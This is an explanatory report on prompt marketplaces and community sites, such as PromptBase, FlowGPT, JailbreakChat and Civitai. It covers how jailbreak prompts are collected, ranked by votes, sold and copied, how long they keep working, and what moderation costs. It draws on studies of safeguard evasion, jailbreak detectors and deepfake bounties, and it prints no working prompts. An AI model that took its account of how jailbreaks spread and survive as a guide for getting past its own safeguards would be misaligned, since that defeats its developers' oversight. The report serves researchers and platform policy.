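# Prompt marketplaces and other third-party platforms in AI misuse

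## What prompt platforms are and what they trade

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives an AI model to steer its output. It can be one question or several pages that set out a role, a format and a list of rules. Prompt platforms are third-party websites and apps that host, rank, sell or run prompts written by their users. They act as intermediaries between model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the people who use the models. Much of what they carry is ordinary, such as templates for product photographs and marketing copy, study aids, and fictional characters to talk to. Some of it is designed to make a model do things its developer has tried to prevent.

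Model makers use several safeguards against that. They train the model to decline certain requests, give it standing instructions before the user's words, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and suspend accounts that break their rules. A jailbreak prompt is written to get past these measures, so that the model produces what its maker has trained or instructed it to refuse. Writing one takes skill, but other people can then paste it in without any particular skill or access to the model's code.

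A prompt is text, so it can be copied for free, and the author loses nothing when a stranger uses it. It works about as well on the thousandth use as on the first, until the model maker changes the model or learns to recognise the wording. Results still vary because a model's answers differ from one run to the next. According to the *Prompt Submission Guidelines* of PromptBase, a marketplace that opened in 2022, its staff test each submission and check that the output is very similar to the seller's examples, but they don't expect an exact match.

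Because anyone can copy a prompt for free, PromptBase shows buyers only a title and sample outputs until they pay. Its guidelines therefore exclude any prompt that a visitor could guess from the title or samples. Software compares each new submission with the prompts already on sale, and the company bans users who relist other people's work. The company also bundles the text with things that are harder to copy. PromptBase says a purchase includes four to nine worked examples, a guide by the author, direct chat with the author, a perpetual licence for commercial use, future updates, and a refund if the prompt fails. Updates matter little for a travel-poster template, but for a jailbreak prompt they would probably be worth more than the text, because model makers actively try to stop jailbreaks from working. Jailbreak sellers therefore have good reason to offer a maintained service. PromptBase's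 own rules exclude prompts that get round a model maker's rules.

### One prompt, five parties

Suppose someone writes a prompt that gets a chatbot to compose convincing fake messages from a bank's fraud department, and posts the prompt on a listing site. A stranger copies it, runs it, and sends the messages to a few hundred phone numbers, and one recipient hands over a password.

A prompt's creator knows what it is for and has presumably seen it work, but loses control of it on publication. A subscription scheme that PromptBase (2026) launched in February is a harmless example. When a creator withdraws a prompt from the scheme, new downloads under it stop, but subscribers who already downloaded the prompt keep their copy.

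The listing site can see the prompt's text, the account that posted it and any accounts that paid for it. It can refuse the listing, lower its ranking, delete it or ban the author. But once someone pastes the prompt into another company's chatbot, the site can't see what the chatbot produces, how often, or who receives it. Deleting the listing only stops future visitors from getting the prompt there.

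The model maker, by contrast, receives the request on its servers with an account attached, and it can refuse the request, suspend the account, or train the next version of the model to resist the prompt. But pasted text looks the same as typed text, so the company often cannot tell whether the user wrote the prompt or found it somewhere, let alone where. If an intermediary runs the prompt and forwards every request under its own account, the model maker may see one large customer instead of thousands of people. If the user runs a downloaded model on a home computer, the model maker sees nothing. When the prompt is for sale, the model maker's staff have to buy it to read it.

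Only the stranger sees both the prompt and its output, and the stranger chooses the targets. The person who loses the password sees a text message with no sign of a prompt, a platform or a model. Any complaint will therefore go to the bank or the police, who have no obvious reason to contact the site where the prompt is still posted.

The model maker and the listing site each have information the other could use. A model maker with a copy of the listings could search its traffic for the prompts listed, and a listing site that knew which prompts were being used in fraud could deal with those first.

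### Listing, ranking, selling, running, installing

How much a platform can see and stop depends on what it does with the prompt. If a site only lists prompts, users take the text and run it elsewhere. If the site runs them, it sends the text to a model and returns the answer, so the use passes through its own systems. Prompts can also come as packages of instructions that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) installs and follows, perhaps without its owner reading them.

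Current figures for the platforms' size vary in reliability. *6 Best AI Prompt Marketplaces (Compared)* (Dubey, 2026), a useful recent survey on a web agency's marketing blog, reports that PromptBase, AIPRM and FlowGPT were all live in November 2026. Dubey's total for PromptBase comes from a competitor's review, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The Civitai figures below are old, and the site may have grown or shrunk a good deal since.

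| Platform | What it does | What it handles | Size and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase | Lists, ranks, sells, runs | Prompt templates for text, image and video models | About 330,000 prompts in October 2026, per Dubey; live |
| AIPRM | Lists prompts and inserts them into other companies' chat windows | Mostly marketing and search-engine prompts | More than 5,400 public prompts and over 2 million users, by its own count; live |
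| FlowGPT | Lists, ranks, runs; creators can also sell packs | Prompts, custom chatbots, fictional characters | Live; its owner now also runs a companion-chat app |
| Poe | Runs | Custom chatbots on several makers' models | Operating under its owner, Quora, in 2026 |
| GPT Store | Lists, ranks, runs | Custom chatbots on OpenAI's models | Opened January 2024; free to use since May 2024 |
| Civitai | Lists, ranks, runs; hosts bounties | Image models, LoRAs, images | 3 million registered users in November 2023; 23.2 million monthly visits in April 2024; live in July 2026 |
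| Reddit and Discord communities | List; Reddit also ranks by votes | Prompts as free text | No overall count; groups form, split and close |
| Registries of agent skills | List, install | Agent skills | Newest type; prompts.chat, a free library of prompts and skills, had about 176,000 stars on GitHub in November 2026, per Dubey |

In the table, a custom chatbot is a general model that a user has given a standing prompt and published for others to talk to. A LoRA is a small add-on file that changes what an image model can draw, for example by enabling it to draw a particular person's face.

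Public counts can leave out most of what a service stores. The software directory ustack.app, citing the company's site, lists more than 345,000 private prompts for the browser extension AIPRM, over sixty for every public one. Outsiders cannot review the private prompts. User counts also vary by source. In March 2025, the extension's store listing, in which AIPRM advertised some 4,500 prompts, showed 1,000,000 users, half the number AIPRM now claims on its home page. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

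FlowGPT has changed the most. In March 2024 The Express Tribune described it as an "ecosystem" of AI apps, with a recommendation feed and a page for each app showing its creation date, number of uses and recommended model. Some of the apps were jailbreaks. The company has since moved into AI companionship. Its chat app *Emochi*, rated 18+, sells subscriptions for $12.99 to $19.99 a month, as well as a virtual currency. Emochi's revenue comes from the time customers spend in conversation, and they may never see the prompt behind the character.

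The GPT Store is a borderline case, since OpenAI owns both the shop and the model. It belongs in the table because users write the standing prompts, and because it combines the two viewpoints in one company, as OpenAI can see both the text of each custom chatbot and how it is used. Poe falls between the two arrangements. It runs its users' chatbots on other companies' models, and in its *Usage Guidelines* it reserves the right to remove any bot that breaks those companies' policies. Poe can therefore enforce a model maker's rules against an author whom the model maker may not be able to identify.

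Discord groups are the hardest on the list to observe, because many admit members by invitation and search engines do not index their messages. The self-hosting option at prompts.chat creates a different problem, since anyone can run a private copy of the whole library, and deletions on the main site do not affect that copy.

### Content, tool, or something in between

In June 2022 the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right "politically incorrect" board and let it post there over 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its staff debated it publicly and eventually blocked all access to the model. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

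Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, start from this episode. They argue that a hosted model is both content and a tool, and that each role undermines the usual way of dealing with the other.

A model is content because it retains some of the data it was trained on. GPT-J, the model that Kilcher built on, has memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data and can reproduce it. A model can also piece together information that appears in no single source, such as a biography compiled from scattered facts. A moderator cannot find this material by opening the file, and it may come to light only after many people have used the model.

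A model is a tool because people can use it to do things. A single vile image upsets those who see it, but someone can connect a model that makes such images to an automated system and flood the internet with them. Gorwa and Veale write that a moderator might judge what the developer intended, what people have done with the model, or what they could do with it. These correspond roughly to the legal ideas of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intent is the easiest for a platform to assess, because the other two require foresight or monitoring of what happens off the site.

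The two scholars did not extend this to prompts. They define a model marketplace as one where users can upload models, and they exclude the GPT Store because it doesn't allow this. It is therefore unclear how much of the argument applies to prompts, which are plain text.

The problem of hidden content mostly does not apply to prompts, which contain no memorised data and which a moderator can read in full, usually in a minute or two. But reading a prompt may not reveal whether it is harmful. A jailbreak prompt need not contain any dangerous facts, because the harm lies in what a model writes in response, so a filter that scans listings for harmful material can pass it as clean.

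A prompt has no abilities of its own. It may work on one company's model and fail on another's, or stop working after an unannounced update. A listing site that tried to judge what a prompt could do would be judging someone else's product, and would have to do so again whenever that product changed. Judging what people have done with a prompt is no easier, for the reasons given above. Intent is easier to judge, because an author who wants readers for a jailbreak prompt has to tell them what it is for. A general model can serve thousands of purposes, so prompts are easier to moderate by intent than models are.

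Gorwa and Veale also ask when the law should treat a model as equivalent to an image it could produce. One possibility they raise is the moment when someone publicises the prompts that produce the image. On that view, a published prompt is the missing part of a tool, because it gives people access to an ability that the model already had but most of them could not use.

A platform that sells only a prompt can fairly defend itself by saying that the prompt is plain text and needs someone else's model to run. That defence weakens as the platform supplies more of what the buyer needs to use the prompt. A PromptBase purchase comes with 20 free credits for running the prompt on the site, and sellers can convert a prompt into an app and earn money each time someone runs it. On Poe, the user talks to a finished chatbot without handling the prompt. An agent skill may include code, which makes it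 software, and Civitai's LoRAs are model files rather than text. PromptBase acknowledges the ambiguity in its guidelines, where it writes in a single sentence that "prompts are just text" and that it refuses adult prompts anyway to stay on good terms with payment processors.

### Who else wants a jailbreak prompt

People share jailbreak prompts for good reasons too, and any rule for platforms has to reckon with them.

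Safety testing is the clearest case. A prompt that beat the safeguards of one model version is an easy way to test the next. Model makers can write their own test prompts, but a small firm building a customer-service bot on another company's model probably lacks the staff to do so. A public collection gives the firm prompts to try before launch. Researchers who study how safeguards fail want the prompts people actually share, because prompts invented in a lab may look quite different.

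Other users look for jailbreak prompts because a model has refused them for no good reason. Safeguards sometimes block harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is lethal or a novelist asking for a plausible poisoning. Using a jailbreak to get these answers hurts nobody, though it usually breaks the model maker's terms. But a jailbreak prompt seldom unlocks only the one harmless request, and everyone else who visits the page can use it too.

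These uses call for different kinds of site. Testers and researchers can accept registration, a delay before publication, and a page with no button for running the prompt, and they would benefit from labels showing which model version each prompt worked on. The refused novelist and the fraudster both want a prompt that works immediately, in one click. The research case therefore supports an archive much better than it supports an app store of jailbreaks. The novelist's complaint is better addressed to the model maker, who can correct the refusal for everyone, although this doesn't help people until the correction is made.

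Hugging Face considered this sort of separation for Kilcher's model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model might stay online if Kilcher added fuller warnings and switched off the features that let visitors chat with it or deploy it in one click. Researchers could still have downloaded it. Staff instead blocked the model completely, so nobody found out whether the added inconvenience would have deterred the pranksters.

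## How sites collect and rank jailbreak prompts

Anyone who wants a working jailbreak prompt can write one or try those that other people have posted. Many posted prompts never worked well, or worked on a model that has since changed, so trying them at random can take hours. Prompt platforms shorten the search by gathering the prompts, labelling them and putting the ones users liked at the top.

Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened JailbreakChat in early 2023. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert stocked the site with prompts seen on Reddit and other forums, along with some Albert had written. Visitors could add prompts, try existing ones, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked.

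### A year of shared prompts

Most figures on how jailbreak prompts circulate come from a single study, *Do Anything Now*. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They classified 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

| Source | Prompts collected | Jailbreaks | Dates of the prompts |
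|---|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit communities | 1,055 | 425 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| FlowGPT | 8,754 | 405 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| AIPRM | 3,930 | 25 | January to June 2023 |
| JailbreakChat | 79 | 79 | February to May 2023 |
| Two public datasets | 216 | 2 | Undated |

About one in 22 prompts on FlowGPT was a jailbreak, compared with one in 157 on AIPRM. AIPRM's users are mostly marketers, which may explain much of the gap. The researchers also used different counting methods. They relied on the tag "jailbreak", chosen by uploaders, on FlowGPT, but searched AIPRM for the word in the title, description or prompt, which would have missed any jailbreak that didn't use it.

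Shen and colleagues picked sources where people share prompts, including some that existed only for jailbreaks, so the overall 9.3% does not estimate how common jailbreaks are among prompts in general. From the largest Reddit community, they took only posts that users had labelled as jailbreaks or something similar, so all 176 prompts from there count as jailbreaks.

A bigger problem is that the uploaders' tags may be wrong. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly (0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but that figure measures only their agreement with each other, not the accuracy of the tags. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used the same project's data to build a training set for jailbreak detectors. It started from 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks, compared with 1,405 in the original study, and discarded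 1,036, all from FlowGPT. Most of those were long role-play scripts for explicit content that nobody could reuse for another request. Only about a third of the 2,674 met the paper's strict test for a general-purpose jailbreak. A single-purpose prompt can still break a model maker's rules, but FlowGPT uploaders often seem to have used "jailbreak" to mean adult content.

This affects the study's best-known result, the move from forums to websites. Up to August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. But the AIPRM prompts stop in June and the JailbreakChat prompts in May, so from September the only website in the data is FlowGPT, the site with the doubtful tags. Part of the shift may be a boom in explicit role-play on that one platform. The researchers had other reasons to see a real change, because users had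 begun to package a jailbreak prompt with a model and release the pair as a service, while the forums did more of the promotion. The shift toward websites is probably real, but the 75% figure is much less certain.

The models in the study are also long out of use. About 90% of FlowGPT's jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Many of the shared prompts worked on the models of 2023, and the ones that few people had copied worked nearly as well as the famous ones.

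### From upload to revision

Uploading scattered prompts to a website puts them in one place. Before JailbreakChat, a searcher had to read through forum threads in which prompts sat among jokes, complaints and news. Website visitors had less to read, but they got older prompts than forum regulars did. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks into families of similar wording and found that a family reached websites an average of 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. FlowGPT also required uploaders to name the model each prompt was for, which spared visitors some useless attempts.

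Tags matter most on a general site. Without a jailbreak tag, a FlowGPT visitor would have had to open about twenty ordinary prompts for every jailbreak. Moderators can use the tag to pull up the same list, so an uploader who tags a jailbreak is either confident that the site will not act or doesn't much care whether it does.

Voting shows visitors how well a prompt worked for other users. On JailbreakChat, staff briefly checked each submission, and then logged-in users could vote for prompts that worked and against those that failed. According to Piet and colleagues, the front page listed prompts by net votes (votes for minus votes against). The site had fewer than eighty prompts, so a visitor could have tested them all by hand, but the ranking let visitors start with the prompts other users had rated highest. Forum comment threads provided similar but rougher information, since commenters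 often discussed whether a prompt worked.

Users then copy prompts to other sites. Over 90% of the 131 families in Shen and colleagues' data held fewer than nine prompts. These small families appeared on two sources on average, posted by two accounts over 42 days. The larger families spanned seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread a prompt when it works and abandon it when it doesn't. That may well be true, but a family with more prompts would appear in more places and over a longer period even if people copied at random.

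Very few people revise jailbreak prompts. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. Just 28 kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, a Discord account, posted 36 prompts across three servers in 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. Some people may have run several accounts, so there could be fewer than 28 persistent authors. These authors matter more than the others to people looking for jailbreaks, because they are likely to post a replacement after an update. A platform with limited staff would also do better to investigate these 28 accounts than the 632 that posted once.

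Revisions to jailbreak prompts seem to have coincided with updates to ChatGPT. The prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released updated versions. However, the study found no reliable link between a prompt's length and its success.

### What a vote counts

On JailbreakChat, users were supposed to vote for prompts that had worked for them. They could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working would in principle fall in the ranking. But vote totals also reflected a prompt's popularity and age.

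Popularity comes in through the ordering. Visitors start at the top, so the top prompt gets the most trials, and if it works even moderately well it also collects the most new votes. A better prompt in fortieth place may get no trials at all. The results from 2023 fit this picture, since prompts that had spread to few places succeeded almost as often as those that had spread widely. (Spread is not the same thing as votes, but both reward a prompt for being seen.)

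A prompt's age affects its rank because votes accumulate. Suppose a prompt gains 900 net votes in the spring and stops working in June. Its total would return to zero only if 900 more people voted against it or 450 of its supporters changed their upvotes to downvotes. People who have found something else that works have little reason to go back and vote.

Piet and colleagues built this distinction into a simple model of how users choose prompts. A novice chooses prompt *i* with probability $v_i/(v_1+\dots+v_m)$, where $v_i$ is the prompt's net vote count and $m$ is the number of prompts on the list. For an experienced user, who looks at how fast votes are arriving, the model replaces $v_i$ with its rate of change, $dv_i/dt$. Both versions exclude prompts with negative values. Suppose a list contains only an old prompt with 900 net votes that gains one a day and a new prompt with 100 that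 gains nine a day. The novice picks the old prompt nine times out of ten, and the experienced user picks the new one just as often. The two types of user are assumptions, and nobody observed real visitors choosing. But the model shows how much information is lost when a list displays only the vote total.

Vote totals also depend on which model each voter was using. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests of 3,212 prompts on a range of models. Only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% worked no more than one time in ten on any model. The rest, nearly nine in ten, were reliable on some models and weak on others, or erratic on all of them. A single total that combines votes from people using different models will therefore mislead many of them. JailbreakChat had this problem within weeks of GPT-4's release,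 when, as Metz noted, one of its featured prompts worked only occasionally on the new model.

Voters may also disagree about what counts as success. One person votes for a prompt because the model stopped refusing, while another tries the answer and finds it vague or wrong. Even trained annotators with written criteria differ somewhat. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cites an agreement score of 0.823 out of 1 for one set of human labels, and notes that some apparent errors by automatic judges may instead reflect doubts about the labels. Casual voters probably agree much less, since each has a different request in mind.

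A prompt's vote total mainly reflects its past popularity and, to some extent, whether it works. Recent votes, split by model version, would be far more useful to searchers, and a site could add that feature with little work.

### Who gains from a public ranking

The case against public rankings is that they give working prompts to people who could not have written them. A list ordered by votes also shows these people which prompts more experienced users favor. They can use a prompt the day it is posted, while model makers need time to respond. Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Filters that are separate from the model are quicker to update.

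One argument for the lists is that model makers read them too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used its technology, but warned or banned users who kept breaking its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts in 2023 and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Brockman added that the company was considering a bounty programme.

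Outside researchers have also used the public prompts to test jailbreak detectors. Piet and colleagues, whose funders included OpenAI and Google, recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat and used the changing votes to simulate which jailbreaks people might have tried on each day of 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own earlier labels, it missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in a thousand.

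These rates somewhat overstate how well the detector works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test were repeat draws from only 76 JailbreakChat texts, each paired with a different harmful request, and half of those draws followed the novice rule, which favours old prompts. The sampling therefore produced some of the slow change that made detection easy. The detector had learned from jailbreaks posted on public lists, and when it was tested on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the collection, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that had drawn a harmful answer.

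Testers can use shared jailbreaks without publishing a ranking of their own. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark for MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI. The benchmark gives a model the same hazardous requests with and without widely known jailbreaks, and measures how much the jailbreaks reduce its share of safe answers. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has a "resilience gap" of 20 percentage points. The draft covered only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and reported their results without naming them, so readers could not identify the weakest one.

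The best evidence that publicity helps defenders is that some people who share jailbreak prompts try to avoid it. Shen and colleagues found members of some Discord servers asking others not to repost prompts on public sites, so that nobody would detect them. Those members evidently thought that a publicly listed prompt would stop working sooner. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

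The argument that these sites help defenders supports showing the prompts to model makers, but it does little to justify ranking them. A company can automatically run every listed prompt against its own model, a few hundred in an hour or so, and learn much more than it would from strangers' votes. Only people testing by hand need the votes. A site could send new prompts to model makers and show the public an unordered list, or no list at all, and defenders would lose very little.

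### How long a public jailbreak lasts

Shen and colleagues ran their prompts against three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The success rate barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions. On the version OpenAI released on 6 November, about 71% of the widely copied prompts they tested succeeded less than one time in ten.

OpenAI did not say what it had changed, but the researchers concluded that it had probably added a safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves. The model answered forbidden questions with no jailbreak attached about as often as before, so it had not become more cautious in general. But it refused even to add one and one when the request came with one of the jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. There is no evidence of where OpenAI got its examples of these prompts. It could have used the public lists, its own records of what users typed, or reports from researchers,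 including this team, which sent OpenAI its findings.

In 2023, a public jailbreak could last for most of a year. The earliest of the five most effective prompts in the study had been online for more than 240 days. Most of them then failed in a single update. Three prompts from small families still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, while none of the widely copied ones reached 50%. Obscurity may have protected those three, but the researchers tested 129 obscure prompts and only 55 widely copied ones, so they had more chances to find an obscure one that still worked. The researchers also found ways around the new safeguard, so revised versions of a prompt could keep working after the original failed.

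In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) date the improvement earlier. They gathered 2.2 million chatbot conversations and tracked one large dated set over time. The toxicity of users' messages stayed level, but the toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, which they attribute to model updates. Shen and colleagues saw almost no change that month. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful whenever software rated both the user's messages and the model's as toxic. That definition includes an exchange of insults but misses a polite request for malware that gets a helpful reply. The test on dated model versions is therefore better evidence of how long shared prompts keep working.

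No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated that test by following a set of public prompts until they stopped working on current models. The closest measurements are of how long experts take to find a new jailbreak. In December 2025 the UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, six months apart. The testers still managed to jailbreak every system they tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

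These figures help indicate what a listing is worth, but not how long a jailbreak lasts, since one that takes seven hours to find could stop working the next morning. A public list saves its readers little time if anyone skilled can find a jailbreak in ten minutes, but it saves them a working day if finding one takes seven hours. The longer search also gives the finder more reason to keep the prompt private or charge for it.

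Old prompts stay online. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers a year of monitoring by the security firm Bitsight, from July 2025 to July 2026. Bitsight found a free ChatGPT jailbreak that had been on offer on a cybercrime forum since 2023. The fact that a prompt is still posted doesn't show that it works, and Stevens describes the early copy-and-paste prompts as largely unverified and often useless.

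However, hackers still use simple jailbreaks in real attacks. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes Cisco researchers' study of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed. The hackers had used simple jailbreaks while writing malware and looking for security flaws with AI coding tools. Prompt histories do not show whether a hacker copied a jailbreak from a website or made it up.

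Researchers who want strong jailbreaks now tend to look beyond public prompt sites. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, British and American government testers, and academic papers. None came from a public prompt site, and experienced testers wrote most of them while attacking safeguards in live use. One paper's selection is thin evidence, but together with the institute's figures it suggests that a prompt copied from an open list is now unlikely to work against the best-defended models. A prompt that works on a downloaded model keeps working for as long as people keep the file, because the model's maker cannot update a copy on someone else's computer.

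### Where the prompts circulate now

Reddit closed its jailbreak community in December 2025, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that its users were filling up Discord servers. By then, JailbreakChat, the specialised site that ordered prompts by votes, was no longer maintained. Shen and colleagues recorded no new prompts there after May 2023, though archived copies include vote counts up to late December.

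According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the monitoring company Open Measures found in 2026 that jailbreakers had divided their work by platform. People come across jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram. They also promote them on X, often with links to the Discord groups, although the report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, called the description of X's role more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. Stevens's list overlaps with this one and adds GitHub code repositories and direct messages.

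Both accounts come from companies that sell threat monitoring, and neither counts prompts by site as the 2023 study did, so they can't show whether FlowGPT and similar sites still host most public jailbreaks or whether the trade has moved back to chat groups. If it has moved, people looking for jailbreaks no longer have a ranked list. 4chan has no vote-ranked front page, and Telegram channels show messages by date, so newcomers have to rely on the poster's reputation or a seller's word.

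## How sales, commissions and bounties shape what gets made

Most people who posted jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and FlowGPT in 2023 gave them away. Other platforms let contributors earn money, and take a share of it or charge users in some other way. How a platform makes money affects what people make for it and how much it can spend on checking their work.

### What each kind of income rewards

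PromptBase takes a 20% commission on marketplace sales. Individual prompts cost between $2.99 and $29.99, according to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026). A seller needs many buyers to earn much at those prices, and PromptBase's submission rules favour prompts with broad appeal. The site asks for templates with blanks for the buyer to fill in, and declines ideas it considers too narrow. One example it gives of a narrow idea is a prompt for 3D pictures of doctor animals with moustaches, which it suggests widening to animals with jobs.

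A jailbreak that works for any request would pass this test, because any request can fill its blank. PromptBase keeps such prompts out with a separate rule, and the commission alone would give it no reason to do so. Jailbreaks are risky to sell, though, because a model maker may disable one the week after a customer buys it, and the customer will then want a refund.

Some marketplaces charge sellers less, or nothing. The software review site G2 lists a 0% fee at PromptBase when the buyer arrives through the seller's own link. Relevance AI, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, takes no cut of sales, so its sellers pay only the card processor's fee, typically 2.9% plus 30 cents. A marketplace that earns nothing from a sale has to pay for any checks on listings out of other income.

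PromptBase's subscription scheme costs $19 a month, or $14 a month on an annual plan, for ten downloads. The creator gets $1 per download. A monthly subscriber who uses all ten leaves the company $9 before costs, and one who uses three leaves it $16, so the company benefits from a catalogue that attracts subscribers even if they use little of it. The flat rate rewards creators for having many prompts in the scheme, and PromptBase suggests that someone with 30 could make an extra $30 to $50 a month. By default, the scheme includes prompts priced at $6.99 or less that are over 60 days old and have not sold in the past 60 days. Because these prompts are older, the scheme suits poster templates much better than jailbreaks.

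A free site funded by advertising or investors needs visitors, so it gains from anything that attracts them, including content that breaks its rules. Makers can profit from the traffic too. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 listings for image models whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one large hosting site prohibits or restricts. Forty of these listings, mostly for pornography and deepfakes, also advertised a service that creates and runs social media accounts in bulk. The people behind that service seem to have valued the models mainly as a way to find customers.

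Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz. Users pay a dollar for 1,000 Buzz and spend it on the site, for example on tips for people who make models (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, 2026). The company gets its money when users buy Buzz, so its income depends on users wanting something enough to buy more, not on any particular model selling.

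Users can also offer Buzz as a bounty by describing the work they want and naming a payment, which other people then compete for by making it. Sellers on commission need to please many customers, but a bounty needs only one, so a single fan can pay for an image model of a minor streamer's face that would attract few other buyers. PromptBase runs a job board on a similar principle. The client pays $4.99 to start a contract and puts the price of fixed-price work in escrow, where the site holds it until the client accepts the result. PromptBase's previous system for custom prompts took 20% of the creator's earnings.

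Makers can also take payment outside the hosting site, which then earns nothing from the sale and may have no record of it. The largest operation that Wang and colleagues found covered 668 model listings on three sites, mainly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Nearly all linked to the same two documents. One was an order form with commission prices for 649 characters and art styles, and the other showed 914 completed commissions. A different maker sold models and images on Ko-fi, a site for paying creators, and had more than 3,000 payments recorded there. Another gave away a light version of a model on Civitai and offered the full version on Patreon.

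### What a check costs

The figures in this example are illustrative, apart from the 20% commission. The marketplace earns $1 each time a $5 prompt sells. If a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends five minutes on each submission, a review costs $1.25, so the marketplace needs two sales to cover it. PromptBase has said its marketplace fee also helps pay for payment processing. At the typical rate that Relevance AI quotes, the card fee on a $5 payment is about 45 cents. That leaves the marketplace 55 cents per sale, so it needs three sales to cover the review.

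On this arithmetic, a marketplace would make more money by reviewing nothing, since it earns the same $1 per sale whether or not it has read the prompt. It needs some other reason to review, such as the cost of refunds or the risk of a penalty. Let $E$ be the expected penalty for publishing a harmful prompt, which is the size of the loss (a fine, a lawsuit, a closed payment account) multiplied by its probability. If the marketplace already knows that a prompt is harmful, refusing it is more profitable when $E$ exceeds the commission it would have earned, which is $2 for a prompt that would have sold twice.

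Finding the harmful prompts costs much more, because staff have to read the harmless ones as well. If a share $h$ of submissions is harmful, the marketplace spends $1.25/h$ dollars on review for each harmful prompt it finds. Suppose each of those would have made $s$ sales, at $1 commission per sale. Reviewing everything then pays when

$$E > s + \frac{1.25}{h}$$

The table shows how large the expected penalty per harmful listing must be, if reviewers catch every harmful prompt.

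| Share of submissions that are harmful | If a harmful prompt would sell twice | If it would sell 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $14.50 | $212.50 |
| 1 in 100 | $127 | $325 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,252 | $1,450 |

If one submission in 100 is harmful and would sell twice, the expected penalty per harmful listing has to exceed $127 before a marketplace has a financial reason to look for harmful prompts. If only one harmful listing in 200 led to a penalty, that penalty would have to exceed $25,400. If reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful prompts, the $127 threshold rises to about $158. A fairly small threat is therefore enough to make a marketplace remove harmful prompts it knows about, but the threat has to be many times larger to make it look for others.

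A marketplace can also ban a whole category without reviewing each prompt. It then loses the commission on the category's acceptable prompts, which it may tolerate if the category sells badly or the possible loss from allowing it is very large. That would explain PromptBase's ban on explicit prompts, since losing a payment processor could stop every sale on the site. If a marketplace earns $100,000 a month in commission and an explicit listing carries a one-in-1,000 risk of losing a month's income, the expected loss from that listing is $100, while the commission on it may be $2.

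The extra cost of a safety check at PromptBase is probably well below $1.25, because its staff already test each submission and that test should expose most jailbreaks. The company tests prompts because customers pay for them. A free site doesn't have that reason to test every prompt, so charging money can lead to more checking, even though it can also increase the temptation to profit from misuse.

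### Paid requests on Civitai

The best evidence on what people ask for when they can pay comes from Civitai's bounties. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. (They call this 14 months, but the dates span a little over 15.) About 84% had ended with an award. Around 62% asked for a LoRA (an add-on file for an image model), and 30% asked for finished images. Most requests were therefore for a reusable tool, which can circulate long after the bounty closes.

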